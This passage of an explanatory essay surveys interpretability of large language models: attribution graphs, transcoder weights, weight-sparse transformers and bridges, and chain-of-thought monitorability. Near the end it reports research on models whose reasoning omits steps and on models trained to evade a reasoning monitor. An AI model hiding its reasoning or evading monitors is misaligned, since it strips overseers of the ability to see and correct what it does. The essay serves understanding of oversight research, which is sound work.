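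An attribution graph is a post-hoc explanation by the definition used here, since a separate method constructs it. Haiku is therefore not locally transparent even for the successful quarter of prompts. Unlike SHAP, the graphs describe steps between the input and the output, and researchers can test predictions about those steps. But the graphs are hard to read. Even after researchers remove the unimportant parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers had to group the features by hand to produce the two-step explanation about Dallas.

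Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions of the approach by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Reading the weights for every prompt

Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should ultimately produce interpretable units and connections that hold for all inputs, but they concede that an attribution graph is valid only locally.

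The transcoder offers a way to explain the network globally, because part of the connection between two features is a weight that is the same for every prompt. But with millions of features, many pairs have large weights between them even though the two are never active together, so those weights never affect an output. Scaling each weight by how often both features are active removes much of this interference, but also discards some real information, especially about features that suppress each other.

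Most of the connections made sense when the researchers restricted the domain to the 10,000 sums *a* + *b* with both numbers between 0 and 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. For example, features that promote answers ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Outside such narrow domains, they found the global connections mostly hard to understand.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the problem by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to examine.

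The researchers measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it while everything else was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuits are also necessary, since removing only their nodes severely damages performance on the task.

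A circuit covers more than an attribution graph and less than the whole model, because it describes what the model does on every input of one type. In one model, a circuit determines whether to close a nested list with two brackets. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over a hundred. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, an error they had not yet seen. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

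For a given total number of parameters, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read, but makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed both shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to use this method to build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Rudin's argument that readable models are often nearly as accurate as less readable ones concerns noisy tabular data, and nothing similar has emerged for language.

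Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. The circuits also connect to the rest of the model, which complicates their interpretation. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, nine of which matter for the task, while the nested-list circuit has well over a thousand.

Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, training the two together with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of one into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of the quotation type and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. If the approach scales, researchers might be able to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, in a frontier model without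 rebuilding the whole model in sparse form. So far the evidence comes from two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) found that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models. The zero weights need no interpretation, so most of a sparse model's parameters can now be individually accounted for in some way. In Lipton's terms, this is progress towards decomposability but not towards simulatability. One weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, and a model with millions of readable weights is no easier to grasp as a whole than a decision tree with a million readable questions.

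### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For an ordinary reader, this is the most accessible account of a single output. It is not strictly a post-hoc explanation, since it comes first and the model can use it to produce the answer. If the text included every step of the computation, the model would be locally transparent to any reader.

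However, a model generating its answer can draw on the prompt and its own internal activity as well as the text it has written, so it can use information that it never wrote down. Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas without mentioning Texas. If a lender's language model writes that an applicant has a late payment and then recommends a refusal, the late payment may have caused the recommendation. But the model could produce the same text if the applicant's address had caused both the recommendation and the sentence about the late payment.

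Researchers therefore study a more modest property, monitorability, which is how well someone can tell from a model's reasoning or actions what it is doing, such as whether it is misbehaving. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning outperform those that see only actions, and that models are typically easier to monitor when their reasoning is longer. It describes frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

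Two reports from late 2026 suggest that this is getting worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect indicators. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, because a model that doesn't need the text can leave important steps out of it. The other is how well a model can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase control over the reasoning text, as can training on text generated by other models. The report describes both indicators as imperfect but predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

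The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

Developers may be able to counteract the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or had taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. But reasoning that predicts the output well does not necessarily describe how the model produced it. If the lender's model always recommends a refusal after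 mentioning a late payment, the text predicts the refusal perfectly, even if the address was the real cause.

### What still requires post-hoc methods

Today's large language models are close to the opaque end of Rudin's spectrum. Several companies publish all the weights of their models, but nobody can follow how those models get from a prompt to an answer. Small sparse models are somewhat more transparent, since a person can understand what they do on a few simple tasks. Concept bottleneck models are transparent in their last step, as long as the concepts do not leak extra information and the prediction does not bypass them.

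Nearly every question about a large model's output requires a post-hoc method, but some are much easier to answer than others. A lender can check whether the model would have recommended a loan without the late payment by editing the application and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. Finding out which internal steps led to the recommendation requires something like an attribution graph, which may not yield an answer, and any answer must be tested on the model itself. It is harder still to find out whether the model ever penalises applicants for their address. The lender can estimate how often this happens by testing many applications, but cannot rule it out by reading the weights, as it could by reading the loan card.

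A lender can avoid some of these questions by using the large model only to extract the three features from an applicant's documents as plain values, and letting the card make the decision. Nobody would then need a post-hoc method to find out how the features led to a refusal. It would still be unclear why the model counted a particular payment as late, but an officer could usually check the bank statement to see whether it was.
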